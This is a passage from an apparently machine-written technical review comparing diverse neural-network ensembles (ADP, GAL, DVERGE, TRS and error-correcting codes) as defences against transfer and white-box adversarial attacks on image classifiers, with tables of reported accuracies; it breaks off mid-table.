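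| Shu and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | On one random member |

Adding an attack to an existing search would not be enough to fill the gap. Since the evolved pools of Zaidi and colleagues did little better than random ones, a fair test would need to compare the evolved ensemble with one selected from a random pool, as well as with a plain averaged one. Otherwise, the effect of selection might be mistaken for an effect of evolution. The ensembles' members would also need to be about equally hard to fool individually, since evolution might simply find sturdier networks. The attack images would have to come from surrogates that the search had never used, or the evolved ensemble would have the same unfair advantage as the networks of Kotyan and Vargas.

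The computation required may explain why such a study is hard to find. At Bartoldson and colleagues' ratio of nine to one, adversarially training 400 candidates would take as much computation as 3,600 ordinary training runs. Ordinary training would make the experiment feasible, but a white-box attack would probably reduce every ensemble's accuracy to almost zero, as it did for the single networks evolved so far. Differences in robustness between the ensembles would therefore be likely to appear only under transfer attacks.

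## Diverse, averaged and single networks compared under transfer attacks

No evolved ensemble has been tested against a plain one, so the best evidence comes from ensembles whose members were trained by gradient descent to differ from one another. These comparisons can show whether a given kind of difference between members stops transferred adversarial images, however the difference arose, but not that mutation and selection would produce it.

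### Ten averaged networks against one

Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues (2018) presented *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks* as the first paper to rely on an ensemble as the only defence. They trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and averaged the outputs. Their iterated gradient-sign attack took eight steps with a perturbation budget of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, smaller than the standard 8/255 (about 0.031). The attack used the gradient of one network, and the table compares that network's accuracy with the ensemble's.

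| How the ten networks differ | One network, clean | Ten averaged, clean | One network, attacked | Ten averaged, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starts only | 79.8% | 84.5% | 11.9% | 52.3% |
| Slightly different architectures | 79.0% | 84.0% | 11.4% | 52.6% |
| Different random samples of the data | 78.2% | 84.2% | 12.8% | 56.2% |
| Random noise added to the training images | 71.6% | 76.9% | 30.8% | 67.4% |

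The comparison favours averaging because the single network faces a white-box attack, while nine of the ten ensemble members face a transfer attack. The proper baseline would be a second single network classifying the same images. Much of the lead in the last row comes from noise making each network harder to fool, which has little to do with diversity.

Strauss and colleagues also attacked the ensemble as a whole, using the average of all ten gradients. For networks with different random starts, a single FGSM step at 0.03 did more damage this way, leaving accuracy at 33.0%, compared with 45.4% when the attack targeted one member. With eight steps it did less damage, leaving accuracy at 68.3% compared with 52.3%. They suspect that the members' gradients pointed towards different maxima and hindered one another. The step size would have weakened the attack further, because eight steps of 0.0025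 add up to exactly the limit of 0.02, so a colour value that reverses direction even once can't reach it.

The 68.3% therefore probably reflects a weak attack. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) attacked plain ensembles of three, five and eight networks with fifty steps and five random starts. At half the budget, the ensembles' accuracy was between 1.1% and 2.8%.

Strauss and colleagues concluded that ensembles also beat adversarial training, but their baseline was poor. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 17.78% under FGSM, the same figure they give for the undefended network. Either the training gave no protection against the attack it used, or one of the two figures is a copying error.

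### Three kinds of difference to train for

Members of an accurate ensemble have to agree on the right class, but they can differ over the wrong ones. ADP (adaptive diversity promoting), which Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, introduced, rewards this. It takes each member's probabilities for the wrong classes, scales them to a vector of length 1 and makes these vectors the columns of a matrix $M$. The diversity is

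$$ED = \det(M^{T} M)$$

For two members, the diversity equals $1 - \cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between their vectors of wrong-class probabilities. Suppose both give a picture of a dog a probability of 0.7 for "dog". If one gives "cat" 0.2 and "horse" 0.1, and the other does the reverse, the cosine is 0.8 and the diversity is 0.36. The diversity would be 0 if both gave the same probabilities, and 1 if one put all of its remaining 0.3 on "cat" and the other put it all on "horse". When diversity is high, an attack that pushes the first member towards "cat" is less likely to push the second the same way.

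The members train together on the loss

$$L = \sum_k \ell(p_k, y) - \alpha H(\bar{p}) - \beta \log ED$$

where $\ell$ is cross-entropy and $H(\bar{p})$ is the entropy of the averaged output, which is higher when the probability is more spread out. The entropy term is essential. Without it, the best solution is to give the right class a probability of 1, leaving nothing to distribute among the wrong ones. Pang and colleagues derive an equation for the ideal output. With their settings of $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, three members and ten classes, its solution gives the right class only about 59%. Each member spreads the other 41% evenly over three wrong classes of its own.

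On CIFAR-10, ADP raised the error rates of three ResNet-20 networks from 8.3–8.7% to 9.3–9.9%, but lowered their ensemble's error rate from 6.8% to 6.6%. It therefore avoids the loss of ensemble accuracy that Abe and colleagues found when they rewarded disagreement in general. ADP adds only about 10% to the training time.

GAL, the gradient alignment loss, acts on the direction of attack instead. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, wanted to lower the highest cosine between any two members' input gradients. A maximum changes abruptly when another pair takes the lead, so they used a smooth substitute:

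$$GAL = \log \sum_{a<b} \exp\left(\cos(g_a, g_b)\right)$$

This term pushes the most similar pair of members apart most strongly. If the three pairs in a three-member ensemble have cosine similarities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0, they receive 44%, 29% and 27% of the total push. The training loss is the members' average cross-entropy plus 0.5 times this term.

Geometry limits how far the gradients can oppose one another. Two gradients can have a cosine of −1, but the average pairwise cosine among $N$ vectors can't be lower than $-1/(N-1)$, which is −0.5 for three members, −0.25 for five and −0.14 for eight.

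DVERGE is designed to give each member its own fragile features. It adapts the method that Ilyas and colleagues used to show that such features exist. For each batch of training images, the members go through the following steps.

1. Pair every image $x$, say a dog, with a random source image $x_s$, say a ship.
2. For each member $j$, alter the ship within a budget until one of the member's hidden layers responds as it does to the dog. The result still looks like a ship, but member $j$ will tend to call it a dog.
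3. Train every other member $i$ to call the altered picture a ship.
4. Repeat with the next batch, choosing a new hidden layer at random after each pass through the data.

If $f_j^l$ is the response of layer $l$ in member $j$, the altered image $x'_j$ is the $z$ that minimises

$$\|f_j^l(z) - f_j^l(x)\|_2^2 \quad \text{with} \quad \|z - x_s\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

and member $i$ minimises $\sum_{j \neq i} \ell(f_i(x'_j), y_s)$, where $y_s$ is the label of the source image. Unlike in adversarial training, each network learns from attacks on the others, so it can keep any fragile features that they don't use. Yang and colleagues expected this to preserve more clean accuracy.

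### Thirty attacks on every ensemble

Yang and colleagues trained all these ensembles on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20 members and attacked them in the same way. Their surrogates were three separate plain ensembles of three, five and eight ResNet-20 networks. On each surrogate, they ran PGD with momentum from three random starts and two attacks designed for transfer, using two loss functions for every attack. This produced thirty altered versions of each picture, and a picture counted as correct only if the ensemble classified all thirty correctly. The figures are averages over three training runs, each tested on 1,000 pictures.

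| Ensemble | Clean | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 3 members | 93.9% | 9.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain, 8 members | 94.4% | 9.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ADP, 3 members | 92.8% | 20.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ADP, 8 members | 93.4% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GAL, 3 members | 88.3% | 76.6% | 39.8% | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| GAL, 8 members | 92.4% | 75.1% | 21.7% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
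| DVERGE, 3 members | 91.3% | 83.2% | 51.0% | 15.8% | 1.5% |
| DVERGE, 8 members | 91.1% | 85.2% | 65.0% | 34.9% | 11.2% |

The plain ensemble has no protection at 0.03, just under the standard perturbation budget. The test leaves out single networks, but one could hardly do worse. Adding members doesn't help a plain ensemble even at 0.01, presumably because each new member has mostly the same weaknesses as the others.

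ADP, which trains members to give different wrong answers, helped the least of the three kinds of diversity. It doubled the plain ensemble's accuracy at an attack budget of 0.01, but the gain was gone by 0.03. Spreading the gradients helped far more, though it helped less in larger ensembles, perhaps partly because of the geometric limit. Only DVERGE improved with more members at every attack budget, but it lowered clean accuracy by about three points.

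GAL did better in Kariyappa and Qureshi's own tests, which used one surrogate, an ensemble of five networks with the same architectures as the target. With perturbations of 0.03, the most damaging of five attacks left a plain ensemble of five ResNet-20 networks with 8.6% accuracy and the GAL ensemble with 50.0%. Yang and colleagues measured 33.3% for a five-member GAL ensemble, but they required all thirty adversarial versions of an image to fail, which is much stricter than averaging over one attack at a time.

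Some of the gain in the earlier tests may also be due to noise. Kariyappa and Qureshi trained the GAL ensembles partly on noisy images, to spread the networks' gradients apart near each image as well as at it. They don't mention using noise for the plain ensemble. Strauss and colleagues found that noise alone raised their ensemble's accuracy under the iterated attack by 15 points.

### Different members or sturdier ones?

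DVERGE made its ensemble's members vulnerable to different images, as it was designed to. In an ensemble of three, only 3% to 6% of the images that fooled one member at a budget of 0.03 also fooled another. The range was 60% to 70% for ADP, and the figure was over 80% between two of the GAL ensemble's three members. Yet images from the plain surrogates at the same budget cut the DVERGE ensemble's accuracy from 91.3% to 51.0%, fooling it on about 44% of the pictures it had classified correctly.

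Low transfer between members is therefore a poor predictor of how well an ensemble will handle adversarial images made on outside networks. This is probably because an ordinary network uses many fragile features, which DVERGE divides among its members. An attack on one member disturbs only that member's share of the features, but an attack on ordinary networks may disturb every member's share at once. The ensemble also had to classify each picture correctly under all thirty attack attempts.

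Two further experiments suggest that much of DVERGE's protection comes from members that are individually harder to fool. In the first, Yang and colleagues varied the budget for altering images during training. Raising it from 0.03 to 0.07 lowered the transfer rate between three members only slightly, from 8–10% to 3–6%. But it raised the ensemble's accuracy on outside images from 4.2% to 53.2%, and its accuracy under a direct attack with a budget of 0.01 from 22.7% to 40.0%. Five members trained at 0.07 included a pair in which 79% of one network's adversarial examples fooled the other, yet ensembles of five were still more accurate on outside images at 0.07 than at 0.05 (66.5% against 57.2%).

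The second experiment varied the layer used to alter the images. Attacks transferred less between members trained with deep layers, but members trained with shallow layers were individually more robust. The ensembles trained with shallow layers did better against outside images at 0.03.

| Layer used throughout DVERGE training | Accuracy under transfer, budget 0.03 |
|---|---|
| End of the first of three blocks | 50.7% |
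| End of the second block | 50.2% |
| End of the third block | 32.8% |
| Output layer | 37.3% |
| A random layer for each pass | 51.0% |

An evolutionary search that minimised transfer between members would select the deep-layer ensembles, which are much less robust to the attacks that the defender cares about. This casts doubt on the premise that the search selects for the kind of diversity that matters for defence.

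*TRS* (2021) offers a theory of why individual robustness matters so much. It calls a network $\beta$-smooth if its input gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance between any two images. It then derives an upper bound on the chance that a targeted attack, with a limit $\epsilon$ on the perturbation's overall length, makes two networks $F$ and $G$ both give the attacker's chosen answer:

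$$P \le \frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1 + S}{2}}\right) - \beta \epsilon^2}$$

Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the networks' average losses on unaltered images, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss either network has for the attacker's class. $B$ is the maximum size of their gradients, and $S$ is the highest cosine between the two gradients at any image. The bound holds only when the denominator is positive.

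To illustrate each term's effect with invented numbers, suppose the two losses add up to 0.4, with $\ell_{\min} = 5$, $\epsilon B = 1$ and $\beta\epsilon^2 = 0.5$. If the networks' gradients are identical ($S = 1$), the bound is 16.0%. Making them perpendicular everywhere ($S = 0$) lowers it only to 14.3%. Halving their size instead, while keeping them identical, lowers it to 11.4%. If the gradients are perpendicular but the curvature term $\beta\epsilon^2$ is 2 instead of 0.5, the bound rises to 30.9%.

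Two copies of the same robust network can therefore have a low bound, because the formula limits how often both networks fail, whatever the cause. In practice, the bound can indicate a direction for improvement but doesn't provide a usable number. If one of the networks rates even a single image from another class as very close to the attacker's class before any attack, $\ell_{\min}$ is close to zero and the bound no longer applies.

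The training method, also called TRS, adds two terms to the members' cross-entropy loss for each pair of networks:

$$\lambda_a \left|\cos(g_F, g_G)\right| + \lambda_b \max_{\|\hat{x} - x\|_\infty \le \delta} \left(\|\nabla_{\hat{x}} \ell_F\|_2 + \|\nabla_{\hat{x}} \ell_G\|_2\right)$$

The first term is lowest when the gradients are perpendicular. TRS uses the absolute value because exactly opposed gradients would make the two networks contradict each other. The second term shrinks the gradients at the point near each image where they are largest, which should make each network smoother over a wider region.

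The transfer test in *TRS* again used plain ensembles of three, five and eight networks as surrogates, with eighteen PGD attempts per picture. On CIFAR-10, TRS did about as well as DVERGE at the smallest budgets and much better at larger ones. At a budget of 0.06, it kept over 25% accuracy, while every other ensemble fell below 6%. On MNIST at a budget of 0.4, TRS kept over 85% and DVERGE kept 20.2%. The paper describes the loss of clean accuracy as negligible.

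Yang and colleagues reported 6.0% for DVERGE at 0.06 with three members and 22.5% with eight, so the CIFAR-10 gap depends heavily on ensemble size. The scoring is also somewhat unclear, because the paper counts an image as lost if any attempt succeeds but then defines robust accuracy as the share of all attempts that fail, which would give higher figures.

The gradient term seems to contribute little by itself. An ensemble trained with this term alone had 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a direct PGD attack at 0.01. Adding a penalty on the gradient's size at the training image raised accuracy to 15.7%, and the full method reached 50.5%. Zhao and colleagues' results were similar, with most of the benefit depending on the term that reduced each network's curvature.

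However, LOTOS, a more recent method for training ensembles, addresses the problem that making members smoother also makes them more alike. A second bound in *TRS* is consistent with this. It gives a minimum rate of transfer, which rises as the networks' gradients become more similar and rises further if the networks are smooth. Smooth networks behave predictably around each image, so if their gradients agree at one point, an attack on one will reliably work on the other. Smoothing the members without making their gradients less similar could therefore make each one more robust but the ensemble less diverse.

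### Larger perturbations and better-informed attackers

Diversity offers less protection as the perturbation budget grows. *Negatively correlated ensemble against transfer adversarial attacks* (2025) reports that the same image soon tends to fool multiple ensemble members. The DVERGE results fit this, since the accuracy of its eight-member ensemble fell from 85.2% at a budget of 0.01 to 11.2% at 0.07. The earlier calculation for five members with perpendicular gradients also fits, since about 2.2 times the budget would be enough to affect all five as strongly as one.

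NCRE, the remedy proposed in the 2025 paper, builds on an idea from the evolutionary ensembles of 2000. It trains the members to produce negatively correlated outputs, but now to keep them different under adversarial perturbations. The earlier method, EENCL, applied its penalty to ordinary data, where removing it made no significant difference to accuracy. That result is weak evidence about NCRE, because large classifiers can disagree far more on attacked images than on clean ones.

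An attacker may also know how the defender trained the ensemble and build surrogates the same way. Yang and colleagues repeated their test with surrogate ensembles trained by each target's own method. The next table shows accuracy at a budget of 0.03.

| Target | Plain surrogates | Surrogates trained like the target |
|---|---|---|
| ADP, 3 members | 0% | 1.4% |
| GAL, 3 members | 39.8% | 13.8% |
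| GAL, 8 members | 21.7% | 5.4% |
| DVERGE, 3 members | 51.0% | 23.8% |
| DVERGE, 8 members | 65.0% | 32.0% |

This halves DVERGE's accuracy and reduces GAL's by even more. The attacker still knows nothing about the target's weights, so the protection depends partly on the training method staying secret. The drop in accuracy also suggests that separate training runs divide the fragile features in similar ways, or that surrogates trained like the target put more weight on whatever features the target's members still use.

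Plain surrogates produced slightly stronger attacks against ADP. At 0.01, three-member ADP ensembles kept 34.7% against surrogates trained with ADP and 20.9% against plain ones. Yang and colleagues suspect that ADP masks gradients, because direct attacks on it sometimes worked less well than transferred ones. If so, a surrogate trained with ADP would also mask gradients, which would make it a poor starting point for attacks.

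The attacks have also improved. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that uses both convolutional networks and vision transformers as surrogates. It combines gradients from the parts of the image that the networks attend to with gradients from the remaining parts. In the paper's ImageNet tests, it outperformed two leading ensemble attacks by 15.0% and 9.6% on average. The transfer results from 2019 to 2021 are therefore best read as upper limits on how robust those ensembles would be against today's attacks.

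### Diversity on top of adversarial training

The comparisons so far have left out adversarial training, the strongest ordinary defence. Kariyappa and Qureshi included a form of it that needs less computation, called ensemble adversarial training. The networks learn partly from FGSM images made in advance on a separate, fixed network, and "ensemble" refers to the source of these images. Each row below is an ensemble of five ResNet-20 networks, and the attack columns give its accuracy under whichever of the five transfer attacks lowered it most.

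| Training | Clean | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 8.6% | 3.2% |
| GAL | 84.0% | 50.0% | 11.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 87.9% | 65.9% | 30.5% |
| Both | 84.7% | 71.3% | 46.3% |

Training on another network's FGSM images gave more protection than GAL and lowered clean accuracy less. GAL still improved accuracy under attack, by 5.4 points at 0.03 and 15.8 points at 0.09, but lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points.

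Diversity adds less when ensembles undergo full adversarial training. Yang and colleagues trained ensembles against ten-step PGD at 8/255, with and without DVERGE, and tested them on the same thirty transfer attacks from plain surrogates.

| Ensemble | Clean | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 3 members | 77.2% | 73.2% | 68.7% | 62.7% |
| Adversarial training and DVERGE, 3 members | 81.4% | 75.3% | 69.1% | 62.6% |
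| Adversarial training, 8 members | 79.4% | 74.9% | 69.8% | 63.9% |
| Adversarial training and DVERGE, 8 members | 85.0% | 76.8% | 68.7% | 57.9% |

At a budget of 0.03, adding DVERGE to adversarial training in an eight-member ensemble raises accuracy under attack by 1.9 points and clean accuracy by 5.6 points. The gain under attack comes entirely from the higher clean accuracy. The ensemble with adversarial training alone still correctly classifies 94% of the pictures it gets right without an attack, compared with 90% for the combined ensemble. At larger budgets, the combined ensemble is the less accurate of the two under attack.

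DVERGE therefore seems to increase clean accuracy but reduce robustness here. Yang and colleagues describe the two training goals as competing for the networks' limited capacity. Halving the weight of the DVERGE term moved the balance back towards robustness. Adversarial training with a smaller budget might achieve a similar balance without diversity, but they didn't test this. Jasser and Garibay's counter-linking also barely improved the accuracy of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks.

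These results may overstate the robustness of both adversarially trained ensembles. The surrogates had ordinary training, and Mądry and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks are fooled far more often by images from another adversarially trained network than by images from an ordinary one. The aware-attacker test covered only ADP, GAL and DVERGE.

Other methods build diversity into adversarial training. *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (Bui, Le and colleagues) defines a "secure" and an "insecure" set for each member on each image, and uses them to control how attacks transfer between members.

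Yang and colleagues also report training times, which allow a comparison at equal computation. On one graphics card, three ResNet-20 networks took 1.0 hour with ordinary training, 2.0 with ADP, 7.5 with GAL, 10.5 with DVERGE and 11.5 with adversarial training. About 31 ordinary networks could be trained in the time DVERGE takes, but going from three to eight made no real difference, so 31 would probably do no better. Adversarial training takes about as long as DVERGE. With three members, its clean accuracy is 14 points lower than DVERGE's, and its accuracy under transfer at 0.03 is 22 points higher.

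The comparison is less informative about a single large network, since a ResNet-20 has only about 270,000 weights and eight of them together have about a fifth as many as one ResNet-18. Adversarial training needs large networks more than ordinary training does, so it lowers clean accuracy more in these small networks than it would in a large one.

The best CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's survey had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under direct attacks at 8/255. DVERGE's eight-member ensemble had 91.1% clean accuracy and 65.0% accuracy under transfer attacks, which are weaker, with a slightly smaller budget. The combined ensemble reached 76.8% under those transfer attacks, slightly above the single network's result under direct attacks, but its clean accuracy was 8.6 points lower.

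On accuracy alone, a single network is now the better choice, even for a defender worried only about transfer attacks. But it takes far more computation, so an ensemble like DVERGE's may still suit someone who can run only small networks and can't accept a large loss of clean accuracy. We don't yet know whether diversity would add anything to networks as strong as the RobustBench leaders. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Kariyappa and Qureshi tested a weight-averaged network, which would be the natural alternative for a defender who wants to run only one network per picture.

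### What selection would have to find

Evolution can select only from the variety that mutation, crossover and random starts produce. In Ravikumar and colleagues' tests, about 90% of the PGD images that fooled one SGD-trained ResNet-18 copy also fooled another, and this rate hardly varied between pairs. A search through such copies would find no pair with a rate as low as DVERGE's 3% to 6%, however strongly the fitness score rewarded low rates.

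Most evolutionary methods create diversity by varying the architecture, but results from the plain ensembles here suggest that this helps little. Strauss and colleagues gave their ten networks slightly different architectures and gained only 0.3 points under the iterated attack. Kariyappa and Qureshi mixed two sizes of ResNet with two kinds of simpler convolutional network. With ordinary training, this ensemble had 10.6% accuracy under the most damaging transfer attack at 0.03, compared with 8.6% for an ensemble of five ResNet-20 networks. The surrogate contained the same mixture, so an attacker whose surrogate had different architectures might do less well.

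Gradient descent also uses much more information than evolution does. GAL and DVERGE adjust every weight after each batch, according to how the other members respond to the same pictures, while a fitness score provides one number, or at best a few, for each trained network. A more practical design might use gradient descent to make the members differ and evolution to choose the architecture and settings, such as the altering budget, which greatly affected DVERGE.

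DVERGE would be awkward to run on an entire population because every member learns from every other. Each batch involves six combinations of a learner and a source of altered images with three members, and 380 with twenty. Each child would also have to train alongside all the networks it might later join. Applying DVERGE only to the final ensemble would avoid these problems, but it would change the networks after selection has finished.

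*To Tackle Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that fits evolution better because ensemble members don't need to communicate during training. The method, called "weakness allocation", transforms the training data so that each member acquires different non-robust features. Zhang and colleagues report significantly better robust accuracy than most existing ensemble methods, with high clean accuracy. An evolutionary algorithm could treat each network's transformation as an inherited setting and train every child separately. The DVERGE experiments suggest that the fitness score should then measure accuracy on adversarial images from surrogates outside the population, because an ensemble can be poorly protected even when few attacks transfer between its members.

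## Attacks on the whole ensemble, and provable guarantees

DVERGE and TRS gave ensembles some resistance to adversarial images made on other networks. An attacker who knows the members' weights can instead search directly for an image that most of them misclassify. The argument for diversity depends partly on no practical search finding such images within the budget. Researchers have tested ensembles with such searches since 2017, and most of the defences have failed.

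### The ensemble as a single target

An averaged ensemble behaves as one large network, so a white-box attacker can run ordinary PGD on it. Each step on a ten-member ensemble takes ten times the computation of a step on one member.

Sending each query to a random member doesn't prevent this. If each of $M$ members is equally likely to answer, the gradient of the expected loss is simply the average gradient:

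$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_m\left[L_m(x)\right] = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \nabla_x L_m(x)$$

The right-hand side contains no randomness. An attacker who follows it looks for an image that fools as many members as possible, and an image that fools all of them works whichever member classifies it.

If a defence has too many random outcomes to list, the attacker can average over a sample of them, but must do so at every step of the attack. Mixup inference, a defence for single networks, blends each picture with randomly chosen others before classifying it. Its inventors computed several perturbations separately, averaged them at the end and measured about 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients at each step, and accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the same network's 42.5% without the defence.

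### Do weak defences add up?

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether several weak defences combine into a strong one. They attacked, among other defences, an ensemble of specialists for MNIST. For each digit, one specialist learns only the digits that attacks most often confuse with it, and a second learns the rest. With a generalist that learns all ten digits, the ensemble has 21 networks. Its designers expected that no image could fool all the relevant networks at once, so disagreement would expose an attack. He and colleagues attacked the sum of the networks' losses and succeeded on every image they tried, with all the relevant networks agreeing on the wrong digit.

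They also combined three detectors, which flag suspicious CIFAR-10 images, and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. An attack on all three together still worked. Images made to evade one detector evaded the other two only 21% and 18% of the time, which suggests that the detectors were quite different, but images made to evade a second detector evaded the others 51% and 92% of the time. He and colleagues suspect that the combination added so little because of this kind of transfer.

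Three of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues later bypassed were ensembles, all tested on CIFAR-10. In the second and third rows, the new attack has a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

| Ensemble | How its members differ | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, budget 0.01 | Probabilities for wrong classes | 48.4% | 0% |
| Error-correcting codes | Each separates the classes differently | 57.4% | below 5% |
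| EMPIR | Numerical precision of weights and activations | 13.5%, at a budget of 0.1 | 1.5% |

ADP looked robust because the original attack stopped too early, not because the defence hid anything from the attacker. Larger steps cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running the attack until it stopped improving cut it to 10%. Repeated attempts and a different type of attack reduced it to zero. In the DVERGE experiments, plain ensembles kept between 1.1% and 2.8% accuracy at the same budget, so ADP's kind of diversity seems to offer no protection against a white-box attacker.

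EMPIR combines three networks by majority vote, so fooling two of them is enough to fool the ensemble. Tramèr and colleagues instead attacked the average of the networks' probabilities, but this mismatch hardly affected the attack's success.

A larger ensemble, *ATHENA* (2020), trains each member on pictures transformed in a different way. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) divides ATHENA's 72 transformations into reversible ones, such as flips and quarter turns, and irreversible ones, such as blurring and compression. Among members with reversible transformations, PGD images transferred 59.7% of the time on average. Attacking a single well-chosen member cut the ensemble's accuracy to an average of 32.6%.

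Ensembles with irreversible transformations kept about 50% accuracy, and adding members made little difference. Liao and colleagues conclude that the limited protection comes from the transformations, not from combining many networks. The 50% figure may overstate the ensembles' robustness, because the researchers couldn't carry perturbations back through these transformations and tested the ensembles only with transfer attacks.

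*Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (2024) is a defence that builds an ensemble inside one network. It feeds in noisy copies of the picture at several resolutions and attaches a small classifier to several of the network's layers. A rule called CrossMax combines their scores:

1. Shift each layer's scores so that its favourite class has a score of 0.
2. Shift each class's scores so that the highest score from any layer is 0.
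3. Give each class its third-highest score, and choose the class with the highest result.

One or two layers that strongly favour a wrong class therefore can't decide the outcome. The defence did well under AutoAttack. Its gradients also looked meaningful, because perturbing a blank image towards "cat" produced cat-like shapes, as it often does in robust networks.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues replaced CrossMax with an ordinary average, attacked that version, and tested the resulting adversarial images on the full defence. The table shows accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255, and each PGD row adds to the attack in the row above.

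| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD on the full defence | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With gradients averaged over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Accuracy fell to 10.9% and 13.6% when the better of this attack and a second one was used for each image. The test used only 100 images, so these figures could be off by several points, but the drop from AutoAttack's result is far too large to be due to chance.

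The first version of this evaluation mistakenly allowed perturbations ten times too large, because each stage of the attack measured the budget from the previous stage's output. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's inventors, found the mistake. Zhang and colleagues now save the finished images and check them with a separate program.

These cases don't prove that every diverse ensemble must fail. *CARE* (2024), a study of ensembles in security applications, reports that the literature is still unclear on whether ensembles increase robustness. But every careful test by someone other than the inventors has counted against the premise that attackers can't search for joint failures.

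### Signs of gradient masking

The error-correcting ensemble shows how gradient masking can arise by accident. To compute the loss, its code squashed each member's output into the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm, applied another squashing function and took a second logarithm. Some of these steps nearly cancel out mathematically, but in computer arithmetic, rounding can reduce the gradient to zero. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the raw outputs instead, which alone brought accuracy below 20%. Repeatedly targeting every wrong class lowered it further.

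The original results contained a warning sign, because the ensemble still had nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. With that budget, an attacker can turn every picture the same uniform grey. No classifier can tell identical pictures apart, so true accuracy on ten equally common classes can't exceed 10%. The higher reported accuracy proves that the attack missed adversarial examples.

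Other signs come from comparing attacks. An iterated attack should beat a single-step one, and a direct attack should beat images transferred from another network. An attack designed for the defence should do clearly better than one that ignores it. In ADP's original results, an attack that started from the unaltered picture tended to beat the same attack with a random start. ADP also appeared more robust than an adversarially trained network at a budget of 0.02, by 30.4% to 27.8%. Tramèr and colleagues took both results as signs that the attacks hadn't finished.

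Zhang and colleagues used two further checks. First, they plotted the loss around a picture in two directions, one of them towards an adversarial example. The surface was covered in sharp spikes, which mostly disappeared when they fixed the random noise, so gradients computed on the full defence were unreliable for finding adversarial examples. Second, they tested the attack itself by retraining the network's last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found only 60% of these examples.

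An evolutionary search that attacks its candidates would need such checks. If the attack is weak, selection in every generation favours networks with masked gradients over robust ones.

### When the weights are secret

Defenders can reply that transfer attacks are the more realistic threat because few attackers will see the weights. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the best transfer attacks typically succeeded less than half the time. An ensemble that stops most transfer attacks could therefore be useful even if it fails under a white-box attack.

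That reply has become weaker as transfer attacks have improved. Attacking several surrogates at once helps, but each one adds computation. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoid most of this extra computation by randomly drawing four surrogates from a pool of twenty at each of the attack's ten steps. Each network has a $0.8^{10}$, or 11%, chance of never being drawn, so on average the attack uses about 18 of the twenty.

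The next table shows how often their momentum attack succeeded on ImageNet pictures at a budget of 16/255. All twenty surrogates were convolutional networks.

| Surrogates | Average of eight targets | Vision transformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same four at every step | 72.6% | 54.7% | 52.0% |
| Four drawn afresh at every step | 88.4% | 77.3% | 78.6% |
| All twenty at every step | 93.2% | 85.5% | 87.4% |

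Diversity therefore helps the attacker too. The large budget probably inflates the success rates, but the surrogates' variety clearly affects them as well, because the first two rows use the same budget and amount of computation.

Adversarial training held up better in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. Going from one surrogate to four more than doubled the momentum attack's success rate against the transformers, but raised it only from 40.6% to 43.4% against an adversarially trained network. That network also misclassified 39.7% of images under the plain iterated attack, so many of its errors may have little to do with the perturbation.

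Secret weights offer less protection if the attacker can send queries. According to Tramèr and colleagues, attacks that use only the predicted class can match gradient-based ones if they run long enough. A defender who relies on secrecy therefore also has to limit queries or detect the attack.

The defenders also reply that making attacks harder has some value even if they still succeed. The specialists ensemble required perturbations 81% longer than a single MNIST network did, and the three detectors required perturbations 60% longer than an undefended CIFAR-10 network did. Such an increase could prevent some attacks if the attacker has a strict limit on perturbation length. In the CIFAR-10 case, however, the overall length rose from 0.11 to 0.18, well below the limit of 0.5 that Valentim and colleagues used in their tests. In addition, He and colleagues found that evading all three detectors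 took little more distortion than evading the strongest one alone, so most of the added difficulty didn't come from combining them.

### Error-correcting codes with independent members

Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, returned to the code-based ensemble that Tramèr and colleagues had broken. In this design each class has a binary code, and each member learns to predict one digit of it. The ensemble picks the class whose code is closest to the members' answers. A small example has three classes and six members:

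| Class | Code |
|---|---|
| Airplane | 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| Bird | 1 1 1 1 0 0 |
| Frog | 0 0 1 1 1 1 |

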